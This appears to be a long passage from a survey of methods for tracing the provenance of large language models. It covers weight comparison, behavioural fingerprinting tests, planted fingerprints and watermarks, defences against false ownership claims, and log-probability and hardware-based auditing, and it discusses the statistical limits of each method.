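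*AWM* (Zeng, 2026) reports a larger test of a method that aligns weight matrices before comparing them. The method separated 60 related pairs from 90 unrelated ones without a mistake and took under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. However, a method that wrongly flags 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors on 90 independent pairs. MDIR's p-value is useful here because it comes from a mathematical argument about random weights rather than a count of past errors.

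### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Shao and colleagues cite two public disputes as proof that fingerprinting works in practice. One is the 2024 dispute over Llama3-V, a model they attribute to a student group at Stanford. The best-known evidence in that dispute was behavioural, since Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters, as MiniCPM could.

Zhang and Goldstein explain that in such a test, the defender shows the suspect model a rare inscription and checks whether it gives the correct modern character a much higher probability than an unrelated model would. They describe the inscriptions as oracle-bone script, whereas Yang and colleagues refer to the Tsinghua Bamboo Characters.

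Someone who trusts only weights would say that this evidence leaves too many possibilities open. Llama3-V's makers could have copied MiniCPM's weights, obtained its private training data, or trained on its answers. Comparing the weights would separate the first possibility from the other two. Zhang and Goldstein add that the best test questions may be private, in which case outsiders can't repeat the test. Still, the behavioural evidence was enough to make two of Llama3-V's makers apologise to MiniCPM's developers and withdraw the model.

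### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5

The second dispute began in July 2025, when Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community, argued from the models' weights that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Qwen-2.5 14B is not divided this way. They alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had used Qwen's weights to build a larger mixture-of-experts model and then continued training.

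Their evidence came entirely from the two models' published weights. The attention-spread curves correlated at 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs in their twelve-model comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The matrices outside the attention layers also had similar patterns. As a check, Yoon and colleagues examined a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that its developers had openly upcycled from a smaller one, and its curves stayed close to the smaller model's.

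Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation that month. It said it had not built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it reused.

The correlations are hard to dismiss, especially because the same method later did so well on LeaFBench. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the usual range suggests, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated models score that high. Yoon and colleagues argue that their fingerprint must be robust because it survived Pangu's reported training on 13 trillion tokens. This is circular because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. They also say that Pangu's core contributors were probably aware of misconduct, which comparing weights could not establish.

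Matching the individual weights would be a stronger test than comparing their spread. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in their MDIR experiments, and Shao and colleagues count Zhang and Goldstein's paper among those suggesting a Qwen origin. Zhang and Goldstein are more careful, listing Pangu under "models of unclear origin" and saying that their method is not designed to accuse anyone directly.

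### What the weights leave open

A match shows that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first. MDIR can't determine which two of three related models are closest or reconstruct the model they all came from, so the defender still needs release dates or other records. Comparing weights also reveals little about a student model that learned from another model's answers without inheriting its weights. He and colleagues' "distilled" example doesn't test this case, because that DeepSeek model started from Qwen's weights.

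The biggest limitation is access to the weights. Zeng and colleagues tried to address this by having developers compute HuRef's products privately and publish only a fingerprint, a computer-generated picture of a dog. Models with similar products should yield similar pictures. In their test, 72 college-educated people answered 94.74% of the questions about the pictures correctly.

A dishonest developer could publish a random dog image as its fingerprint, or publish the fingerprint of one model and serve another. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues later added zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove cryptographically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. The developer first commits to a set of weights, then proves that both the fingerprint and the service's answers came from them. This would give customers weight-based evidence about a closed service,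 but only if the operator agrees to provide the proofs, and an operator hiding a stolen model has good reason to refuse.

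## The view that behaviour, properly tested, is enough

An operator that hides its model's weights still has to answer customers' questions. A second view is that these answers are enough to identify the model if the defender tests them properly.

The argument starts from habits that training gives a model and that have little to do with the quality of its answers, such as favourite words or a stock phrase for refusing a request. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked several models for a random string of four digits. Llama-2-13B-chat always gave "4529", and Vicuna-7B always gave "1234".

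A derivative keeps many of its source's habits, because fine-tuning usually makes only limited changes to a model that has already had far more training. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared derivatives with a range of possible parents on two benchmarks. The true parent gave the most similar answers in 93% of cases on one benchmark and 89% on the other.

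A single habit is poor evidence because other models can share it and a new system prompt can change it. Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B also always answered "1234", and Llama-2-13B-chat switched to other numbers when Gubri and colleagues changed its system prompt. The defender therefore needs to ask many questions. Zhang and Goldstein object that models of different origins can give nearly identical answers, but a defender can put the same questions to models known to be unrelated, count how often they agree with the suspect, and check whether the source agrees more often.

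### The common procedure

Most behavioural tests follow the same steps:

1. Choose the questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings.
2. Collect the answers, often several for each question, because most services pick words partly at random.
3. Extract features, which turn the answers into something a computer can compare. A feature might be the first word of each answer, the frequency of each number, or a list of numbers from an embedding model that represents the answer's meaning.
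4. Compare the suspect's features with the source's and, ideally, with those of unrelated models.
5. Apply a threshold to decide whether the match is close enough.

### LLMmap's eight questions

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, built a tool for security testers who want to know which model an application uses. They borrowed the idea from tools that identify a computer's operating system by sending it malformed network traffic and seeing how it reacts. They compiled about 50 promising questions, then used a simple search to pick eight that worked well together.

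The questions include requests for information about the model itself ("What's your data cutoff date?"), harmful requests that most models refuse, ethical questions such as "Is racism wrong?", and sentences that mix languages. False answers can also help identify a model. SOLAR-10.7B's answers, for example, identified it as GPT-3, probably because the model's training data included text from OpenAI's models. Phi-3-mini's answers identified it as GPT-4, while those of the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly identified them as Phi. These answers would mislead a defender who took them at face value, but a defender who already knew each model's usual mistake could use it to tell the models apart.

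An existing embedding model converts each question and answer into numbers. A small neural network, with about 8 million trainable parameters, then combines the eight pairs and predicts the most likely model. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on answers from 42 models, using 75 configurations for each. The configurations varied the system prompt and the randomness settings, and some added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. They tested the network on system prompts and settings that were not in the training data.

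The tool correctly identified the model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions, and about 90% with three. Its accuracy was lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. This is a mistake if the defender wants the exact version, but it supports the claim that derived models keep behaving like their source.

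Those figures are for a closed-set test. A second version of LLMmap produces a signature for the suspect and matches it to the nearest one in a database, so a defender can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models that had been in its training data. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training but put its signature in the database, accuracy fell to 81%. They also added a classifier to recognise when a suspect was missing from the database. Its accuracy, a little over 82%, is the figure that matters most in a real investigation.

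### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

A customer paying for a particular open-weight model can check whether the service is running that model, and doesn't need to search a list of candidates to do so. They can run the published weights themselves, send the same prompts to the service, and test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do this in *Model Equality Testing* with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

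MMD compares how similar two answers from the same source tend to be with how similar an answer from one source is to an answer from the other. If the sources are identical, it makes no difference which one an answer came from, and the MMD is zero. For a single prompt, the formula is:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

P is the reference model's distribution of answers and Q is the service's. The answers y and y′ are drawn independently from P, and z and z′ from Q. E means the average over many draws. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are.

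Suppose the prompt asks for a one-digit number, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers "7" 80% of the time and "3" 20% of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. The probability of a match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for two answers from the reference, 0.5 for two answers from the service, and 0.5 for one answer from each. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

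For longer text, Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. This gives partial credit to answers that overlap, which is useful because two long answers almost never match exactly.

Two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance, so the defender needs to know how large an MMD could arise by chance. To find out, the defender can mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the MMD. If 12 of 1,000 such shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.012. The defender rejects the idea that the two sources are the same if the p-value is below a limit chosen beforehand, such as 0.05.

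In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, which the models had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of a model. Gao and colleagues also compared 13 different models with one another, and the test always detected a swap except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

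Other researchers have had less success detecting quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power is below 20% for smaller models, and usually close to 5%. The test is therefore much more reliable at detecting a different model than a quantized copy of the right one.

A difference between two services also doesn't mean that their models are unrelated. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. After a single pass through the data, the test could tell the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time, even when they had fine-tuned it on code and tested it on Wikipedia. The test is sensitive enough for auditing resellers, but it will often report a derivative as a different model.

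The same calculation works for an agent's actions. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a set of scenarios and records which tool it picks in each. It uses the kernel from the example above, in which two observations score 1 if they come from the same scenario and the model made the same choice.

### Does the suspect agree with the source more than unrelated models do?

Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for derivatives, so it allows for some change. Its prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". None has an obvious next word, because almost every model would give the same answer. For each prompt, the defender records each model's most likely next token. If the service picks its words at random, the defender can repeat the prompt and take the most common answer.

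The similarity between two models is the share of prompts on which they give the same token. The defender calculates the suspect's similarity to the source and to each of several control models, which should have similar abilities to the source but not be ancestors of the suspect. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the source significantly more often than with every control.

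For example, suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the source 620 times, and with the closest of 20 control models 540 times. The overall rate of agreement is (620 + 540) / 2,000 = 0.58. If we treat the two counts as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.58 × 0.42 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.022. The actual difference is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08, so:

z = 0.08 / 0.022 ≈ 3.6

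The one-sided p-value is about 0.00015. If the suspect really agreed equally often with both models, a gap this large in the source's favour would occur about 15 times in 100,000.

The counts are not independent, because they come from the same prompts and the same answers from the suspect. A paired test would be more accurate. It would ignore the prompts on which both models agree with the suspect or neither does, and compare how often each model is the only one to agree.

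The defender has also made 20 comparisons, each with its own chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 20, which gives 0.003, well below 0.05. Nikolić and colleagues use the slightly more lenient Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on up to 0.05. The largest of the 20 p-values, which comes from the closest control, is below even the strictest limit of 0.0025, so the source passes every comparison.

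But this shows only that the suspect agrees with the source more than with those 20 models. The two could agree for a reason that doesn't apply to any of the 20, such as similar training data. In Nikolić and colleagues' larger benchmark, pairs of pre-trained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average. The large and medium versions of GPT-2 agreed on 64%, more than the 62% in the example, although neither is a fine-tuned version of the other.

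If the defender had used only distant models as controls, and the closest had agreed with the suspect 330 times, the z-score would have been about 13 and the p-value practically zero. But the attribution would still be wrong if the suspect were a separately trained sibling of the source. Asking more questions would only make the defender more certain that the siblings were unusually alike, so the choice of controls matters more than the size of the p-value.

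The benchmark results support this. The first benchmark has 10 pre-trained models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and 100 derivatives whose uploaders named the base model. The second has 57 pre-trained models and 383 derivatives, all with under 1 billion parameters. Its labels are less reliable because Nikolić and colleagues inferred some of them from the models' names, descriptions or weights. Precision is the share of the test's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of true derivatives it finds.

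| Prompts per model | Precision, first benchmark | Recall, first benchmark | Precision, second benchmark | Recall, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was between 90% and 95% and recall between 80% and 90%. Using more prompts helped the test find derivatives that only faintly resembled their parents, but it also revealed faint resemblances between models that weren't parent and child, so precision fell. A defender who wants to avoid false accusations might do better with fewer prompts.

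These results come from using every pre-trained model in the benchmark as a control. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second. The second benchmark includes specialised models, and a test of a coding model needs other coding models as controls. Four well-chosen controls would probably do better than four random ones, but the defender has to know enough about the suspect to choose them.

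Precision was close to 100% when the defender already suspected a particular parent. But for the false cases in that experiment, Nikolić and colleagues mostly paired a derivative with a wrong parent chosen at random. Few of these wrong parents would have been close siblings of the true parent, which are the hardest models to rule out.

Nikolić and colleagues cut the number of prompts the test sends to the suspect model from 3,000 to 500, without losing accuracy, by choosing prompts on which the known models tend to give different answers. However, the standard statistical guarantees no longer apply, because the prompts are no longer a random sample.

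### Prompts that draw a set answer from one model

TRAP searches for its prompts much as ProFLingo does, using the source's weights. It starts with a request for a random string of digits and adds a suffix of 20 tokens. The defender picks a target number at random, then adjusts the suffix until the source reliably gives that number. Other models should still answer more or less at random.

At first, Gubri and colleagues' search produced suffixes that contained the answer in some form, such as "thirty-one" or "quatorze" for the target 314. Any model might have picked up on those clues, so the researchers banned hundreds of words and symbols that could stand for numbers in several languages.

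A random number is a useful target because the defender knows roughly how often a wrong model would guess it, which is 1 time in 10,000 for four digits. With four-digit targets, the three source models that Gubri and colleagues tried gave the target between 95.2% and 100% of the time, with false-positive rates between 0.01% and 0.2%. The 0.01% is not a measured rate but the theoretical chance of a lucky guess, which they used as a minimum. Longer targets are harder to guess, but it is also harder to get the source model to produce them. With five digits, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the target only 76.8% of the time.

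TRAP is meant to confirm that a service uses one specific model. It remained fairly reliable under ordinary changes in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Llama-2-7B-chat still gave the target number at least 81% of the time at temperatures below 1. Some system prompts reduced TRAP's reliability much more, so failing to get the target number is poor evidence that the service uses a different model.

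In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed prompts that also work on derivatives, such as the one that makes a model say the sun rises in the north. A prefix that hinted at the wrong answer could elicit it from any model, so they build the prefix only from fragments of words and exclude the target word. They also optimise it for several prompt templates at once, because the suspect model's operator may add unknown text around the customer's question.

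The defender then sends the suspect a set of these questions and counts how many get the intended wrong answer. Jin and colleagues stress that a high count is evidence of descent only if it is significantly higher than the count for unrelated models. This method therefore depends on good controls too.

Neither method alters the source model, so a defender can use both on a model that is already public or has leaked. If an operator learns of a question and blocks it, the defender can generate another.

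### Results from late 2026

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested how well a model can be identified from its answers to questions that weren't designed to identify it. They took one model from each of eight families, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, and collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts. A simple classifier using formatting, grammar, word choice and meaning correctly identified which model wrote a single answer 81.41% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

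The classifier was right 80.07% of the time using word choice alone, but only 52.42% using formatting and layout. Modarres and colleagues then had a language model paraphrase each answer in full, and removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation. The classifier still got 55.87% right. This is good evidence that the families differ in more than their use of headings or bullet points.

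Models within a family are harder to separate. When the classifier had to tell apart pairs drawn from four Llama models, it was right between 61% and 72% of the time. The hardest pair was Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, at 61.39%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 81%, because a random guess between two models is right half the time. If the errors were independent, a defender who took a majority vote over 101 answers would be right about 99% of the time.

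Another way to get more evidence is to ask for an answer that contains many small choices. Bruckner's test collects one-word answers through repeated requests. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, instead ask for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in a single reply, chosen by instinct, without counting or calculation. They collected 5,036 replies from 51 models, using prompts in Chinese, Japanese and English.

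Their classifier has two parts. One summarises the sequence, for instance by how often each number and final digit appears. The other uses how each number relates to those before it. Together they identified the right model 92.72% of the time from one reply, 96.06% from two and 97.12% from four. The summary seems to contain most of the information, since a standard neural network using only those statistics scored 91.27%.

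This was a closed-set test, and the training and test replies came from the same three prompts. It shows that the models have distinctive number habits under those conditions, but a reseller's system prompt might change those habits, as it did for Llama-2-13B-chat's four-digit numbers.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, deal directly with unknown settings that control randomness, such as temperature. In their measurements, lowering a model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed its answers slightly more than switching to another model in the same family did.

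DistDNA therefore stores eight fingerprints for each known model, collected at different settings. To identify a suspect, the defender asks it 20 questions, four times each, and an embedding model converts the 80 answers into lists of numbers. For each question, the defender calculates the MMD between the suspect's answers and each stored fingerprint, then averages the results across questions. The defender identifies the suspect as the known model with the nearest fingerprint.

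Hu and colleagues tested this on 115 models and model versions at 36 combinations of settings. The nearest fingerprint belonged to the right model 81.29% of the time, compared with 73.66% for LLM DNA, the best earlier method they tried. With a trained classifier in place of the nearest match, their method reached 89.93% and LLM DNA reached 84.20%.

Repeating questions improved accuracy more than asking new ones. In a smaller study of 30 models with the trained classifier, 80 questions asked once each gave 92.37% accuracy, while five questions asked 16 times each gave 99.77%. Repetition shows how a model's answers to the same question vary, which a single answer can't show.

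DistDNA is much less reliable when the suspect isn't one of the known models. Hu and colleagues added a filter to reject unknown models and set it to accept about 95% of known ones. The filter still accepted 52.17% of the unknown models, and DistDNA misidentified each of these as a known model. The researchers say any claim about theft, licence violations or ancestry needs corroborating evidence.

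## The view that evidence should be prepared in advance

A third view is that people should arrange the evidence before they need it. Meta didn't choose Llama-2-13B-chat's habit of answering "4529", and another developer's model could pick up the same habit, so tests based on habits depend heavily on their control models. A model's owner can instead plant a signal in the model before releasing it, or services can give outsiders something better to check than text.

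The case for planting a signal is that the owner can choose one so odd that an unrelated model would almost never produce it. Suppose the owner trains a model to give set replies to ten secret questions, and counts two correct replies as a match. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, found that models without the signal gave a set reply less than once in 1,000 tries. Ten questions make 45 pairs, so if the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each question and the questions are independent, an unmarked model's chance of at least two correct replies is about 45 × 0.001², or 1 in 22,000. A marked model that gives each reply 90% of the time would almost always pass. The owner can calculate these odds before release, without guessing which models a future suspect will resemble.

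### Secret prompts with set replies

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one way to plant such a signal. The researchers write ten secret prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten are paired with the same reply, ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog". The researchers fine-tune the model on these ten pairs, plus 50 ordinary instructions so that it doesn't start producing nonsense. Fine-tuning a model with 13 billion parameters on these 60 examples took under a minute on one data-centre GPU. To check a suspect model, the owner sends the secret prompts and counts how many get the set reply.

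With the first version, 10 of the 11 marked models gave the set reply to only 32% to 44% of the secret prompts after fine-tuning on larger public datasets. Planting the signal had also hurt the models' general performance. Two changes largely solved both problems. The researchers put each secret string inside a polite conversation in which the user asks an assistant to decrypt a message, and they trained the model only on the reply, not on the random string. They then made 12 derivatives from four marked models. Eleven gave the set reply to every secret prompt, and the twelfth gave it to 75%.

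Another version kept every reply in all 11 models by training only the embeddings and a small add-on that the owner keeps private. But the owner needs the suspect model's embeddings to use the add-on, so the evidence is weight-based and can't be gathered from a closed service.

The marked models sometimes gave the reply to prompts that only resembled the secret ones. In one derivative of Llama 2 13B, 35.7% of such prompts triggered it. An operator who knows the general method could therefore find the reply by chance and train the model to stop giving it.

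### PlugAE's extra token

Yang and colleagues, who found earlier methods unreliable on fine-tuned derivatives, propose a signal that does not change the model's existing weights. Their method, PlugAE, builds on ProFLingo, which searches for a string that triggers a wrong answer. That search is awkward because it can only swap one token for another. PlugAE instead searches for an embedding, whose numbers can change by any small amount.

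The owner looks for the embedding e that minimises this loss:

L(e) = −Σₕ log p(y* | e, h(x))

Here x is a question, h is a template that wraps other text around it, and y* is the chosen wrong answer. For each template, the loss converts the probability of the wrong answer into a penalty. The penalty is 4.6 when the probability is 0.01, and 0.1 when it is 0.9. The owner adjusts the numbers in e until the total penalty is low across a set of questions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the owner trains only about 4,000 numbers.

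The owner then invents a token, such as "mkahg", to go with the embedding and adds both to the model's files. Text without that token gets the same answers as before. To test a suspect model, the owner puts "mkahg" in front of each question and counts the planted wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues marked three models with each method, then fine-tuned them on code for 15,000 steps. The table shows how often the models still gave the planted answer afterwards.

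| Source model | PlugAE | Instructional Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 25% |

The researchers also tested PlugAE on derivatives that other people had made. Those derivatives came from unmarked models, so the researchers inserted the token into each one to simulate descent from a marked model. This is a reasonable shortcut, because the token's embedding had not changed in their own fine-tuned models. An invented token never appears in the training text, so training should leave its embedding unchanged.

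An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 gave 94% of the planted answers, Tulu 2 gave 64%, and Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 each gave 24%. The three CodeLlama models, whose weights had moved much further from Llama 2's, gave between 0% and 6%. Using three tokens instead of one raised Orca 2's score to 72%, but using five lowered it to 52%. Unrelated models scored zero, as expected, since they don't have the token.

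The simulation assumes that whoever makes a derivative does not change the vocabulary. Xiong and colleagues object that a thief could easily spot the extra token in the vocabulary and delete it.

### A watermark that needs only text

Secret prompts don't help an investigator who has a piece of text but no model to query. A watermark in the text could help, but most text watermarks work by adjusting how the owner's software picks each word, so a thief who has the weights can avoid the watermark by running the model with ordinary software. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) instead puts the watermark into the weights of a few sub-networks, or experts, in mixture-of-experts models.

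The owner uses a secret key to draw a "green list", a random quarter of the vocabulary, and to pick three experts in different layers in the second half of the model. They train only those three experts to favour green tokens. The training target adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. With δ = 3, a 25% chance of a green token becomes a target of 87%. Tokens that don't pass through the three experts keep the unmarked model's probabilities as their target.

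To test a text, the owner runs it through their own marked copy and notes which tokens pass through the chosen experts. They count how many of the tokens that come next are green, and use the unmarked model to work out how many to expect:

Z = (H − Σμ) / √Σμ(1 − μ)

H is the number of green tokens, and μ is the unmarked model's probability of a green token at each position. For example, if there are 100 positions with μ = 0.25, the unmarked model would produce 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. If the text has 40, then Z = (40 − 25)/4.3 ≈ 3.5.

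Because the tokens in a text aren't independent, te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold for Z from data instead of treating Z as a p-value. They score four kinds of innocent text: the unmarked model's output, human writing, text from another model family, and text from a fine-tuned version of the unmarked model. They then use the strictest of the four resulting thresholds. For one of the models, a threshold based only on the unmarked model's text would have wrongly flagged 4.7% of human writing, instead of the intended 1%.

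Across eight models, the test detected an average of 92.5% of 300-token watermarked texts and about half of 100-token ones, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The watermark lowered the models' average benchmark accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but it made their text 14% less predictable to another language model, which suggests that it affects writing more than problem-solving.

te Lintelo and colleagues also tried to remove the watermark from two of the models. After 1,000 steps of further fine-tuning, the test still caught 60.4% of one model's texts and 65.5% of the other's. Paraphrasing with a different model worked better, cutting the figures to 34.9% and 57.0%. The watermark also passes to students that learn from the marked model's text.

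False positives rose to about 5% when innocent text came from a model that always picked its most likely next token. The defender may not know that the suspect was using this setting. Even at the intended rate of 1%, an investigator who screened 10,000 innocent texts would get about 100 false alarms.

The owner must also keep the unmarked weights private, since anyone with both versions could compare them and find the three experts. Every kind of planted signal has a similar restriction, because anyone who downloaded a model before its owner marked it can go on using the unmarked copy.

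### How an owner could make a false claim

A dishonest developer could use behavioural evidence to claim a model that somebody else built. Xiong and colleagues point out that fingerprints are especially open to this, because a developer can find odd behaviour in a model they didn't train and claim it as their own.

One safeguard is for the developer to register the test questions with a trusted third party, who records the date. The developer then can't study a rival's model and invent a test to fit it. But they could still register questions that almost any model would pass, and wait for a rival to release a model.

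In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with image classifiers. They slightly adjusted the pixels of each test picture to make their own classifier, the source, more confident of the correct answer. This made the pictures so easy that independent classifiers gave almost the same output as the source. On a set of dog pictures, the average distance between independent classifiers and the source fell from 0.131 to 0.093. The average for classifiers that had reused the source was 0.108, so a test based on this distance would have wrongly flagged the independent classifiers as reusing it.

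In FIT-Print, the owner first chooses a signature, which is a list of +1s and −1s, and then adjusts the test pictures until the source model's outputs produce it. The verifier compares the suspect model's outputs with the signature, not with the source's outputs, so agreement between the two models is no longer enough to support a claim of reuse. If an independent model matched each entry half the time, its chance of matching all 20 entries in a list would be about one in a million. In their experiments, Shao, Zhu and colleagues blocked every false claim, recognised every reused model and wrongly flagged no independent ones. However, they tested only image classifiers, and their main method needs the model's output scores as well as its final answer.

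Russinovich and colleagues' answer for language models is to link the secret questions so that the owner can't choose the replies. They use a hash function, which turns any text into a number in such a way that a tiny change to the text gives a completely different number. The steps are:

1. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, they hash that question together with all ten questions and the whole list of replies.
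3. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, picks the reply.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model to give those replies.

Changing any question changes the hash for all ten. A judge with the questions and the list can recompute the replies to check that the owner followed the procedure. The chance that the hashes would pick ten particular replies is 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. If two developers can both show a valid chain, the model belongs to the one whose chain works on the earliest published version.

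*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a test of these chains on three small models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. The marked models gave seven, nine and eight of the ten replies, and the unmarked ones gave none.

However, the 1 in 10²⁴ figure overstates the protection, because Russinovich and colleagues require only two matches out of ten. Suppose a false claimant asks a rival's model 20 questions and writes a list of replies that includes the model's answers. The claimant can choose ten of the 20 questions in 184,756 ways, and can compute the hashes for every choice without querying the model again. Each choice has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of producing two or more matches, so more than 100 should pass.

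Requiring more matches would make this search longer, but it would also miss models in which fine-tuning had weakened the signal. Registering the questions before the rival's model exists is a better defence. Even then, the claimant could search for questions that most models would answer the same way, the trick that worked on image classifiers. So even when a signal has been planted, the judge should also put the questions to unrelated models as a control.

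An honest owner has a different problem in court: they may have to reveal a secret question to prove their claim, and the thief can then train the model to stop answering it. In Xiong and colleagues' system, iSeal, a registration authority gives the owner a secret encoder that scrambles text, and the owner trains the model to recover the original. Only the judge sends the scrambled questions, and the judge accepts replies close to the right answer in case the thief has tampered with them. iSeal identified all 12 models it was tried on, under more than ten kinds of attack. It depends on an authority and a judge that both sides trust, and Shao, Zhu and colleagues note that the law doesn't yet properly provide for such a verifier.

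### One log-probability per token

An alternative to marking models is for governments or customers to press services to reveal more about what they run. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee looked for the smallest disclosure that would help an auditor. Their auditor doesn't choose the prompts and has no planted signal to look for. The service returns its text as usual, along with one log-probability for each token.

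With those numbers, the auditor can compute a "likelihood gap", the difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same text. Suppose a service reports log-probabilities of −0.2, −1.1 and −0.5 for three tokens, a total of −1.8. If the source model gives the same tokens a total of −1.9 and an unrelated model gives them −4.8, the service looks much more like the source.

Kim and Lee tested 182 variants of models from six families. The gap separated descendants of a known model from other models in the same family, which are the hardest to rule out, with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00. At 0.85, a non-descendant would still outscore a descendant about 15% of the time.

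The method couldn't identify which derivative a service was running or reconstruct a family tree, and it failed when the operator used a system prompt designed to defeat it. Without log-probabilities, the signal disappeared, though comparing texts could still work if the auditor knew the prompts. Kim and Lee conclude that this evidence is good enough for choosing which services to examine more closely, but not for proving a violation.

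An auditor who can choose the text might learn more. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses the family-tree problem and assumes that the auditor can submit any prompt and any reply and get the log-probability of each token in that reply. This requires much more of the service, because it has to score text that its model didn't write. The method also assumes that the auditor knows which tasks people might have fine-tuned the models for.

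Asking for one log-probability per token is a modest demand. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that in March 2025 seven of 11 providers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, already returned at least that much, while Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon's Bedrock and Nebius returned none. But providers have reason to be cautious about disclosure. Several major providers removed or restricted an API setting after researchers showed that it let outsiders reconstruct a model's full output probabilities.

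### Hardware that reports what it is running

An auditor with log-probabilities must still infer which model is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers a more direct method, in which the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The chip hashes the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature, then compares the hash with one for the model they ordered.

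Under heavy load, this protection reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. Zero-knowledge proofs would not need special hardware, but they take far more computing power for large models.

The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs a reliable hash to compare against. Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model by downloading its weights. For a closed model, the only hash comes from the company that made the model. A matching hash then shows that the provider is running the weights that company specified, but not where those weights came from.

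A hash also can't be used to trace derivatives, because changing a single weight changes the whole hash. A company that had fine-tuned and renamed a stolen model could truthfully report the new model's hash, and nobody could use that hash to connect the model to the original. Hardware attestation would therefore protect customers against secret substitution much better than it would protect owners against theft.

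### Signed videos

Some companies already sign their models' outputs. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, examined 605 clips from 19 video models, all bought through the reseller OpenRouter. It tested whether a buyer could tell if a reseller had supplied a clip from a cheaper model or a lower-priced version, known as a tier.

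The clips themselves were poor evidence. A classifier based on how the files were encoded identified which of six models had made a clip 83.9% of the time, but only 45.3% of the time after the researchers re-encoded all the clips in the same way. Calibrating a statistical test well enough to support an accusation would also be expensive. Before auditing 30 clips from a reseller that makes one in ten with a different model, a buyer would need to run the test on 8,943 clips known to come from the advertised model and get no false alarms. At $0.13 to $1.17 a clip, that would cost roughly $1,200 to $10,500.

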